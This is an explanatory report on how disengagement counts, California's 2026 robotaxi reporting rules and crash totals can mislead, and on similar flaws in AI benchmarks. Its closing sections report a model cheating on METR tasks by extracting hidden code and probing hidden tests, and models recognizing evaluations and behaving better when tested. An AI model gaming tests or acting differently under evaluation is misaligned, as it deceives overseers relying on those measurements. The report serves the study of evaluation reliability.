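Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, scored more than three times as high as Waymo and 94 times as high as Nuro. A score of 60,682 would have been about twice Waymo's winning score for 2020. Whether chance could have produced this ranking is a separate question from whether it shows that Zoox had the safest cars.

### How much of the gap could be luck

The ranges in the table come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count varies when events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a company would average *m* disengagements over a given number of miles, the probability that it has exactly *k* of them is:

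probability of *k* disengagements = *m*^*k* × *e*^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

Here *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! is *k* multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. A company that averages 20 disengagements a year will have exactly 20 in only about 9 percent of years. In most years it will have between 15 and 25, even if its cars don't change.

Zoox had 20 disengagements, but its true average for that many miles is unknown. The range comes from asking which averages could plausibly have produced a count of 20:

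1. Start with a low average and raise it until there is a 2.5 percent chance of 20 or more disengagements. This happens at an average of about 12.2.
2. Start with a high average and lower it until there is a 2.5 percent chance of 20 or fewer. This happens at about 30.9.
3. Divide Zoox's miles by each. 1,213,646 ÷ 30.9 is about 39,000 miles per disengagement, and 1,213,646 ÷ 12.2 is about 99,000.

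A reader can estimate the range mentally. A count typically varies by about its square root, which is about 4.5 for a count of 20. Adding and subtracting twice that amount gives a range of 11 to 29, close to the exact answer.

Waymo's range is proportionally much narrower because the company had 174 disengagements. The square root of 174 is about 13, or 8 percent of the count, while the square root of 20 is about 4.5, or 22 percent. The number of disengagements therefore determines how precise a score is, and extra miles help only by adding disengagements.

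The low end of Zoox's range is well above the high end of Waymo's. Zoox drove 27 percent of the two companies' combined miles, so if both had the same true rate, it should have had about 52 of their 194 disengagements, but it had only 20. If the disengagements were independent, the chance of a number that low would be less than one in a million. Zoox's true average miles per disengagement was probably between two and five times Waymo's.

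Disengagements may not be independent, because one bug can cause several before engineers fix it. In an extreme case where disengagements at both companies always came in groups of five, Zoox would have had only four independent events. Its range would widen to roughly 24,000 to 223,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's would be about 14,000 to 27,000. The two ranges would overlap, and the evidence for a real difference would be much weaker. The dates and descriptions in the filings, unlike the totals, could help a reader look for such groups.

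Monthly reports, which the DMV had proposed in 2024, would have made company rankings depend more on luck. At a steady average of 20 disengagements a year, Zoox would have none in about one month in five and four or more in about one month in twelve. A journalist could have reported a perfect month and then a sudden decline, even though the cars had not changed.

### A precise answer to a different question

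The Poisson calculation starts from the reported disengagements, so it can only estimate how often a company reports one. Suppose that Zoox and Waymo had equally good cars and equally cautious drivers on the same roads, with one takeover every 600 miles. If Zoox judged that safety had required one in 100 of its takeovers, and Waymo judged that it had required three in 100, they would report averages of 60,000 and 20,000 miles per disengagement. These are almost exactly the companies' actual scores, yet in this example the difference comes entirely from what they reported. There is no evidence that they counted this way, but the totals don't rule it out.

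Differences in the driving could have the same effect. In the earlier invented example, route mix alone produced a sixfold gap between equally good cars. Zoox's lead over Waymo is only about half as large.

The companies were probably also testing for different purposes. The reports excluded Waymo's deployed cars, so its test miles probably included more new software and new situations. A company that had not yet deployed would have reported the miles it drove with its best software. So Waymo could have scored lower than Zoox partly because it was further along.

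Nuro's 94-fold gap with Zoox is harder to attribute to routes and counting rules, because both would have to favor Zoox heavily to produce it, and chance can't explain it. Nuro's cars may well have needed more help, but Nuro could also have been testing an early system or reporting takeovers that Zoox left out. An official would need to read Nuro's 244 descriptions before concluding that its cars were less safe.

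Statisticians distinguish between precision, which is how little a measurement varies by chance, and validity, which is whether it measures what people think it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low is precise, but weighing yourself on it a hundred times won't correct the error. Similarly, more driving would make the disengagement score more precise but no more valid. If Zoox had driven 100 times as far at the same rate, it would have reported 2,000 disengagements, and its range would have narrowed to between 58,000 and 63,400 miles per disengagement. Readers still would not have known how many takeovers Zoox had left out.

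## Since April 2026: what replaced the count and how far it can mislead

The California DMV replaced the yearly disengagement count with several reports, most of them monthly. Its 2026 order sets out what companies must report about test cars, and the California State Assembly describes which reports also cover deployed cars.

| Report | What a company must report | Permits | Deadline for test cars |
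|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | Each time a test driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" | Drivered testing, deployment | Middle of the next month |
| Vehicle immobilization | Each time a driverless car stops in an active travel lane, can't go on, and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing, deployment | Middle of the next month |
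| Braking event | Each time the automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and sheds 3 m/s or more, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher | Both kinds of testing | 30th of the next month |
| Miles traveled | Each car's autonomous miles on public roads, separated by permit | All | Middle of the next month |
| Crash | Each crash that companies must report to the federal government, in the federal format | All | Same as the federal deadline |
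| Notice of noncompliance | Each police notice alleging that a car broke a traffic law while driving itself | All | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

The first four reports became compulsory 120 days after the regulations took effect. If the regulations took effect on the day the DMV adopted them, the reports became compulsory on August 26, 2026, and the first full month of data was due in mid-October. The *Final Statement of Reasons* mentions data arriving on a "monthly or quarterly cadence." The schedules for test cars are all monthly, so the quarterly one is presumably for deployed cars.

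The reporting sections require companies to send the DMV these data but do not require the DMV to publish them. Companies can also black out what they consider confidential business information if they justify it. News reports about Waymo in November 2026 quoted crash totals from a public dashboard but no figures for system failures, immobilizations or hard braking. If the DMV keeps those figures private, people outside the agency can't use them to make misleading rankings, but they also can't check them.

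### Does a wrong decision count as a system failure?

Suppose a test car detects a pedestrian at the curb. Its software wrongly predicts that she will wait, so the car keeps going. She steps out, and the test driver brakes. Every sensor and computer in the car was working. Under the old rule, this was a disengagement because safe operation required the driver to take over. The new rule doesn't include that condition, so the company has to report the takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure.

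The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction in the automated driving system, or in another part of the car, that prevents the system from "reliably performing" its share of the driving "on a sustained basis." The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited."

A company could argue that a bad prediction is not a malfunction, since the software did what its engineers built it to do. It could add that one mistake doesn't prevent the car from driving on a sustained basis, because the car would have continued normally after the pedestrian had gone. This argument is helped by the DMV's stated purpose, which was to collect data on failures, not on what it called "conservative safety practices."

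The broader reading also has good support. The DMV's definition of driving includes detecting other road users, responding to them and planning maneuvers, so a car that predicts pedestrians badly is not driving reliably. Companies must also give the cause of each system failure. The DMV's list of causes includes the actions of other road users, construction and weather, which would be strange categories to include if only broken equipment counted.

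The word "malfunction" seems to favor the narrow reading, but the list of causes makes the broad one defensible. The DMV could settle this by publishing examples. Otherwise each company will choose which reading to use, as companies did under section 227.50, and the narrow one gives a company a better record.

Google's first report illustrates what the narrow reading could leave out. Of its 341 disengagements, 69 were driver takeovers, and 13 of those seemed to have prevented a contact. Leaving out all 69 would have raised Google's average only from 1,244 to 1,560 miles per reported event. A reader would hardly notice the change, even though the report would no longer include those 13 takeovers.

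The DMV now requires companies to report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. This stops them from leaving out failures that looked harmless in simulation, as Google did, but they can still decide that no failure occurred.

The new rule also gives companies less reason to want test drivers to wait before taking over, because a takeover before anything has gone wrong adds nothing to the count. That incentive was one of Google's objections in 2014, and the DMV has largely addressed it. But the same exemption lets a company describe a dangerous takeover as a precaution. The DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data about a system failure, but it is unlikely to ask about a takeover that the company never reported.

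How companies classify these takeovers will affect their permits. A company that applies to test without a driver must report its system failures from the past year, with all the contributing factors. For a deployment permit, the California DMV asks only makers of Level 3 cars, which still need a human, to report system failures. Makers of Level 4 and 5 cars report immobilizations instead.

### Stops that end by themselves

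The immobilization report covers the blocked streets that disengagement reports missed. A company must state how long the car was stuck, how the company tried to move it and who finally did. It must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stuck within 50 meters of each other. Officials can therefore tell a minor nuisance from a blocked fire station, which was difficult with the old form.

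The definition's weakness is that it counts a stopped car as immobilized only if someone retrieves it or drives it. A car that waits 40 minutes for instructions and then drives itself away is not counted, while a car that an employee drives away after two minutes is. The April 2024 version of Haney's bill would have counted both stops, since each lasted more than 90 seconds.

When a blackout knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were kept on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The Assembly also writes that the cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any car that did so without a human driving it would not count as immobilized, however long it had blocked the street, so the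 number of reportable events that night could be far below 1,593.

The DMV's wording also leaves it unclear whether a stop counts as an immobilization if a remote assistant resolves it. A remote driver steers or brakes the car, while a remote assistant only gives it information or a new task. The definition of an immobilization mentions remote drivers but not remote assistants. Yet the list companies use to report how the lane was cleared includes a command from a remote assistant. Two companies could read this differently and report very different totals for the same stops.

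The incentive is mostly good, since a company can improve its record by building cars that pull out of the lane or recover quickly. But it can also improve its record by leaving a stuck car where it is and hoping the software works out what to do.

### Hard braking

The braking report depends least on judgment because anyone with the speed data recorded by the car's computer should get the same count. An event counts only if the car both brakes hard enough and loses enough speed. A car that brakes at 5.5 m/s² for half a second loses only 2.75 m/s, so the event doesn't count. If it brakes equally hard for 0.6 seconds, it loses 3.3 m/s, or about 7 mph, and the company must report it.

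The company must also give the distance to whatever the car braked for and how fast the car was closing on it. Dividing one by the other gives the time left before a collision:

time left = distance ÷ closing speed

A car closing at 10 m/s on a truck 20 meters ahead would reach it in two seconds and probably needs to brake hard. If the truck is 60 meters ahead and the car is closing at 2 m/s, it has 30 seconds, and hard braking looks like a mistake. Companies must also report what kind of object the car perceived, and one option is "no recognized object." These details would help an official find cars that brake for nothing, which was the complaint behind the federal investigation of Cruise.

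But a hard stop can be the right response to a child in the road, and a car that doesn't brake when it should can have a low count. If the test driver brakes for the child, the stop isn't a braking event, because the automated driving system didn't brake. The incident appears in the reports only if the company classifies it as a system failure.

A company could also lower its count by limiting how hard its cars brake. At 35 mph, a car braking at 4.9 m/s² needs about 25 meters to stop once it starts braking, compared with about 17.5 meters at 7 m/s². The gentler car would have no reportable braking events but would need another 7.5 meters to avoid hitting somebody. This is a realistic worry because Uber had limited its car's hard braking before the Tempe crash, although there is no evidence that any company has responded to California's new threshold this way.

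### Precise locations, but miles without roads

Companies must report the latitude and longitude of each system failure, immobilization and braking event to four decimal places, which is precise to about 11 meters. Anyone with the data could map the events and see whether each happened on a freeway, outside a school or at a difficult junction.

The mileage reports are much less detailed. Companies report miles for each car and permit but still not by type of road, so officials can't calculate a failure rate for freeways. Separating miles by permit is an improvement because it keeps miles with a test driver apart from those without one.

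Dividing hard-braking events by total miles gives a misleading rate, because the events count only on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph, while the miles include every public road. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and brake hard once every 1,000 miles on the faster roads. One does 80 percent of its driving on those roads and reports 80 events, while the other does 20 percent there and reports 20. The first company's cars would appear to brake hard four times as often, although both companies' cars brake hard at the same rate on the faster roads.

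Companies also still test for different purposes, and the new reports do little to distinguish those purposes. A system failure report doesn't have to include the car's identification number or software version, so an official would have to ask whether a cluster of failures came from an experimental release.

### What a police notice can add

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. This is the only new report in which someone outside the company decides that an event occurred. It can also cover an illegal turn that causes no crash, takeover or stop.

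The number of notices depends on how many police officers are watching, so a company could receive more of them just because it operates in a heavily patrolled area. In a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's documents or gives it to a company employee, and the company has to forward it to the DMV. In other cases, the officer must also send the DMV a copy. The California State Assembly points out that a notice has no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV may do with one.

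### The mileage gates

The DMV also introduced minimum test mileages for moving from one permit to the next. A company with light vehicles must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver before it can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 without a driver before it can deploy driverless cars. For heavy trucks, the minimum at each stage is 500,000 miles. Vehicles with a top speed of 25 mph or less need only 10,000.

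The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives no calculation for its two main figures, the minimum mileages for cars and trucks. Both are round numbers, and the truck minimum is exactly ten times the car minimum. The DMV has described the minimums as a way to ensure enough evidence, which raises the question of what evidence that many miles can provide.

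A 50,000-mile test is long enough to reveal common faults. If a car makes a certain mistake once every 5,000 miles on average, it will make it about ten times during the test, and engineers are almost certain to see it. But a mistake that happens once every 50,000 miles has a 37 percent chance of not happening at all.

The minimums are too low to show much about the risk of deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over a little more than three trillion miles of driving, or roughly one death per 80 million miles. At 100 times that rate, a car would still have about a 94 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone, and a truck would have about a 54 percent chance of completing 500,000.

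The rule also doesn't require any particular result from the miles. A company meets the minimum whether it has 500 system failures in 50,000 miles or none. It must drive "throughout" its operational design domain, but the rule doesn't set a number of miles for each type of road, so most of the miles can be on easy roads, and it doesn't require the company to use the same software for all 50,000.

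A smaller requirement applies to changes in driverless testing. Before a company can ask to run driverless test cars on a new type of road, or more than 15 mph faster than before, it must drive 25,000 miles with a test driver. If a car met a closed construction zone once every 5,000 freeway miles and wrongly entered one in 50 of them, it would meet about five during the test. The company would have only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one instance of a mistake that a large fleet would later make regularly.

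The DMV can ask for more information and refuse a permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, even when the company has driven all the required miles. In the *Final Statement of Reasons*, it wrote that it would judge whether trucks could handle their routes by reviewing operational data and each company's safety case, and by requesting information about incidents after granting a permit. The mileage minimums determine only when a company may apply, which makes them more defensible than a passing score would be.

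### The safety case

A safety case is a company's structured argument, with evidence, that its automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries. California now requires companies to describe one when they apply for any of the three permits. The description has to cover cybersecurity, daily operations and the particular risks of machine learning, as well as two subjects that bear directly on the meaning of "system failure":

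- **Functional safety** concerns what happens when something in the car breaks, such as a sensor or a computer.
- **Safety of the intended function** concerns what happens when everything works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, as with the pedestrian whom the software expected to wait.

The DMV therefore expects companies to explain both kinds of danger when they apply, but its monthly reports may capture only the first.

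A safety case can also use evidence that a rate can't express. Suppose a company claims that its cars will not enter a closed freeway lane. It might support this with tests of how well the cars recognize cones, signs and flashing lights, simulations of unusual layouts, and a procedure for stopping the fleet when a car gets it wrong. If a car then drives into a closed lane, the company has to explain which part of the argument was mistaken, even if the last such error was a million miles earlier.

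The drawback is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence. The DMV first proposed asking for a "completed" safety case that showed "compliance with" standards. After companies and others commented, it removed both phrases, explaining that a company has to keep refining its safety case and that no single standard covers automated driving. It also clarified that companies need to describe how their evidence supports the argument but don't have to send all of it. This spares officials a large volume of technical documents, but they may be judging a summary of the evidence.

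The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. Google complained in 2014 that the agency lacked the engineers to interpret disengagement data, and evaluating a safety case takes much more expertise than interpreting a count. A weak argument could look convincing to an official who doesn't know what is missing.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master," according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California.

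In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, and the company paused its freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police nearby, and that he thought he was going to die.

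On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, as a widely shared video showed. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates and reports similar earlier incidents on May 18.

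The DMV imposed the ban on November 11, saying that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Its regulations reserve that term for conditions substantially likely to cause severe injury before the agency can finish investigating. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also restricted its freeway service in other states.

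These incidents would not have appeared in most of the new reports. The cars had no test driver to take over, so there was no system failure to report. Nobody was hit, so there was no crash to report. The braking reports don't cover deployed cars, and a car that keeps moving through a construction zone isn't immobilized. A police officer who saw an incident could have recorded it by issuing a notice. The DMV's public explanation relied on specific incidents and gave no rate.

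It could conclude without a rate that Waymo's repair had failed. CBS News reports that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action and despite an earlier DMV restriction. If a dangerous fault recurs after a company says it has fixed it, that is a problem whether the company's cars have since driven one million freeway miles or ten million.

A rate would still help show whether Waymo's cars enter construction zones more often than human drivers do. The DMV's explanation doesn't answer that question, and readers can't calculate the rate without the freeway miles. Even the number of incidents is ambiguous, since the three cars on Route 101 could be counted as three mistakes or as one mistake repeated by three copies of the same software.

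The DMV's new enforcement powers also let it ban Waymo from freeways in 2026 without stopping the company's service on ordinary streets. In 2023, it could only suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, or persuade the company to cut its fleet.

### 536 of 572 crashes

Crashes are an obvious alternative to disengagements because they are closer to what the public cares about, and a company has less freedom to decide whether one happened. The DMV now requires crash reports in the federal format for both test and deployed cars, and will keep requiring them even if the federal government drops its own rule.

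But a crash total can mislead as badly as a disengagement total. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 (94 percent) of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California in 2026, as of November 19. Waymo also had by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, and the article doesn't give any company's mileage, so these totals can't show whether Waymo's cars crashed more often per mile than others.

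The same figures could mean that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than other companies' cars or more often, depending on Waymo's share of the autonomous miles. If Waymo drove 98 percent of those miles, its cars crashed about 30 percent as often per mile as everyone else's. If it drove 85 percent, they crashed about 2.6 times as often. The rates were equal only if Waymo drove 94 percent of the miles, the same as its share of the crashes.

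The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but its crash rate per million miles was falling. If crashes triple while miles quadruple, for instance, the rate falls by a quarter. The total matters because a city has to deal with every crash, but only the rate indicates how well the cars drive.

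Adjusting for miles driven doesn't account for how severe crashes are. The California State Assembly counted 218 crashes with injuries among those that companies had reported to the federal government since 2021, roughly one in ten. Of these, 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious ones. Many of the other reported crashes were presumably minor bumps, and many crashes are not the autonomous car's fault. Giving every crash the same weight repeats one of the old count's mistakes.

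CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles* reported Waymo's claim that its robotaxis have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it uses for comparison. Serious crashes are also rare, so the percentage can be less certain than it looks. If human drivers would have had 33 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had three, the reduction would be 91 percent, but because of chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. Waymo had also published the claim by the time its public freeway service began, so the figures provide little evidence of how safe that service is. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told Baron that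 freeway collisions are more severe because of the higher speeds, and that construction and police activity can be different there too.

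## 2025 and 2026: the same faults in scores used to judge AI models

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Every model gets the same tasks, so a developer can't improve its score by choosing easier ones, as a car company could in California by testing on empty freeways. That removes one of the worst problems with California's rankings, but several others have reappeared.

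Some writers have drawn lessons for AI from self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues treat the disengagement reports as a warning for people who evaluate medical AI, robots or AI agents, but acknowledge that it is unclear how well their proposals would transfer. A former senior safety adviser to NHTSA drew wider lessons in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* used self-driving cars to argue against a wave of new AI laws, on the ground that real-world results should guide policy. But people still disagreed about what the real-world results from California's test cars meant, even with more than eleven years of them.

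### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself (METR, 2026). METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take skilled people two hours.

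Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer, and in others it packed code into its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
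|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

(11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.)

An invented example shows why the estimate changes so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40 percent of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. Leaving out the three cheating attempts gives four successes in seven, or 57 percent, so the horizon is again longer than 16 hours.

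Apple's score rose in the same way when it changed its counting rule in 2018. METR's standard rule is easy to defend, because a model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the rule may underestimate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and it published all of them with the rule behind each, whereas readers of the disengagement reports usually got one total without the rule used to count it.

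### Two test setups

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compress long conversations.

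The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

Both scores are legitimate, but comparing one kind with the other is misleading. The standard harness score allows a fair comparison between companies' models, while the other score is closer to what a customer gets with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the 99.9 percent. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, news outlets then compared it with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had done this.

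Astra's score is almost 13 times Sol's in the mixed comparison and eight times Sol's when both use the standard harness. Sol would probably also have done much better with the extra memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of preserving reasoning and compressing conversations. An eightfold lead under equal conditions is still strong evidence that Astra is better at these games. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores with clear labels. California's reports never separated city and freeway miles in this way.

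### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its earlier models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

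The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were hard for the earlier model, but that is still about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent, which left little room to measure improvement.

A model could exceed that ceiling if it had already seen the answers. The tasks come from public code, which AI developers also use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, each model could reproduce details of some of the original tasks or fixes.

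OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A review with AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, so the flaws could raise a score as well as lower it.

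A broken task resembles a routine takeover in a disengagement total, because it doesn't belong there but counts as much as everything else.

These two benchmarks are unlikely to be rare exceptions. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other papers, readers couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck, as BMW's second place had been in 2016. Two reviewers judging the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

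### Models that recognize a test

A benchmark with sound tasks and fair marking can still mislead if a model behaves differently because it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) checked whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

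This shows only that models can recognize tests when asked, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that models also consider unprompted whether they are being tested, and act on it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that in up to a third of runs designed to study scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about whether it was in a test. When other researchers altered the signals inside a model that are associated with recognizing tests, its safety-related behavior changed.

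*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" if models behave better in tests. The error is hard to estimate because that requires observing the same model when it believes it isn't being tested.

In California, test drivers and engineers could respond to being measured, but the cars' software could not. A language model may change its own behavior when it is being measured.

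METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught similar behavior in its own monitoring and shared its findings. METR wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of bad behavior, like a falling disengagement rate, can mean that there are fewer problems or that fewer of them are recorded.

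### What Goodhart's law explains

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The law doesn't explain everything that goes wrong with a score. A fault that would still be there if nobody cared about the result has another cause.

Goodhart's law explains well the danger that a test driver will wait too long to take over in order to protect the company's ranking, since the driver would have no reason to wait without the ranking. It may also explain Sol's cheating, if OpenAI's training rewarded the model for passing tests regardless of how it passed them.

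The law doesn't explain the function name missing from the SWE-bench instructions, which would have caused correct fixes to fail even if nobody had published a score. It also doesn't explain the gap between Astra's two results, or why a company that drives on freeways has fewer disengagements than one that drives in the city. Leaked answers make a score too high whether a developer trained on them deliberately or picked them up by accident while collecting public code, but the law explains only the deliberate case.

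Goodhart's law also assumes that the measure was good before it became a target. Miles per disengagement was never a good measure for comparing companies, because they were already counting different events in their first filings. If journalists had stopped ranking the companies, test drivers would have been under less pressure, but the counts still would not have been comparable.

### Scores that inform and numbers with legal force

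A score informs a decision when people weigh it with other evidence and can discount it if it looks wrong. It becomes a gate when a system can't move to the next stage without reaching it. Under a law that prohibited the release of any model with a time horizon above 30 hours, OpenAI could release Sol if METR counted a few test runs with suspected cheating as failures, but not if METR left those runs out.

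Many scores fall between these two uses. OpenAI has not published a passing mark for SWE-bench, but it says such results inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge when a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. A broken task can therefore influence a safety decision even without a formal passing mark.

The best-known number with direct legal effect is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which puts it in a category called systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

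The provider must then notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the main duties: evaluate the model, reduce its risks, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and misuse. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

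California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. In both laws, crossing the threshold adds duties but doesn't prohibit release, so neither threshold is a passing score.

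Compute is much easier to check than a disengagement count. For many language models, a standard approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 50 days, they would complete about 1.7 × 10^25. Developers have to reserve the chips in advance, so they should know before training begins whether they will exceed a threshold.

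Someone still has to decide which computing counts as training, although SB 53 settles part of this by including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the count doesn't depend on whether safety "required" a particular operation, the question that made disengagements so hard to count.

Training compute is a weak measure because it shows what went into a model, not what the model can do. In the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort, with the same training. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model from fewer operations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the EU's threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had not committed to an update. An old threshold can therefore catch many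 ordinary models while missing a smaller one that is unusually dangerous.

The AI Act has some protection against this. The Commission can use other criteria to put a model in the same category even if it falls below the threshold. The criteria listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also says benchmarks should supplement the threshold, although this would bring back the problems of broken tasks and unequal test setups.

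Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only for internal research or tests before putting them on the market. California's reports had the opposite gap, since they covered testing and stopped at deployment.

### Thresholds that depend on judgment

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe something dangerous a model might be able to do. Without a reliable time horizon for Sol, METR had to judge whether it had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR concluded that it had not, because other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models.

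METR had also combined several kinds of evidence in an earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and considered this together with the absence of risky changes in the model's design, its training incentives and what it could do in the outside world. This approach can still work when one measurement fails, as it did with Sol.

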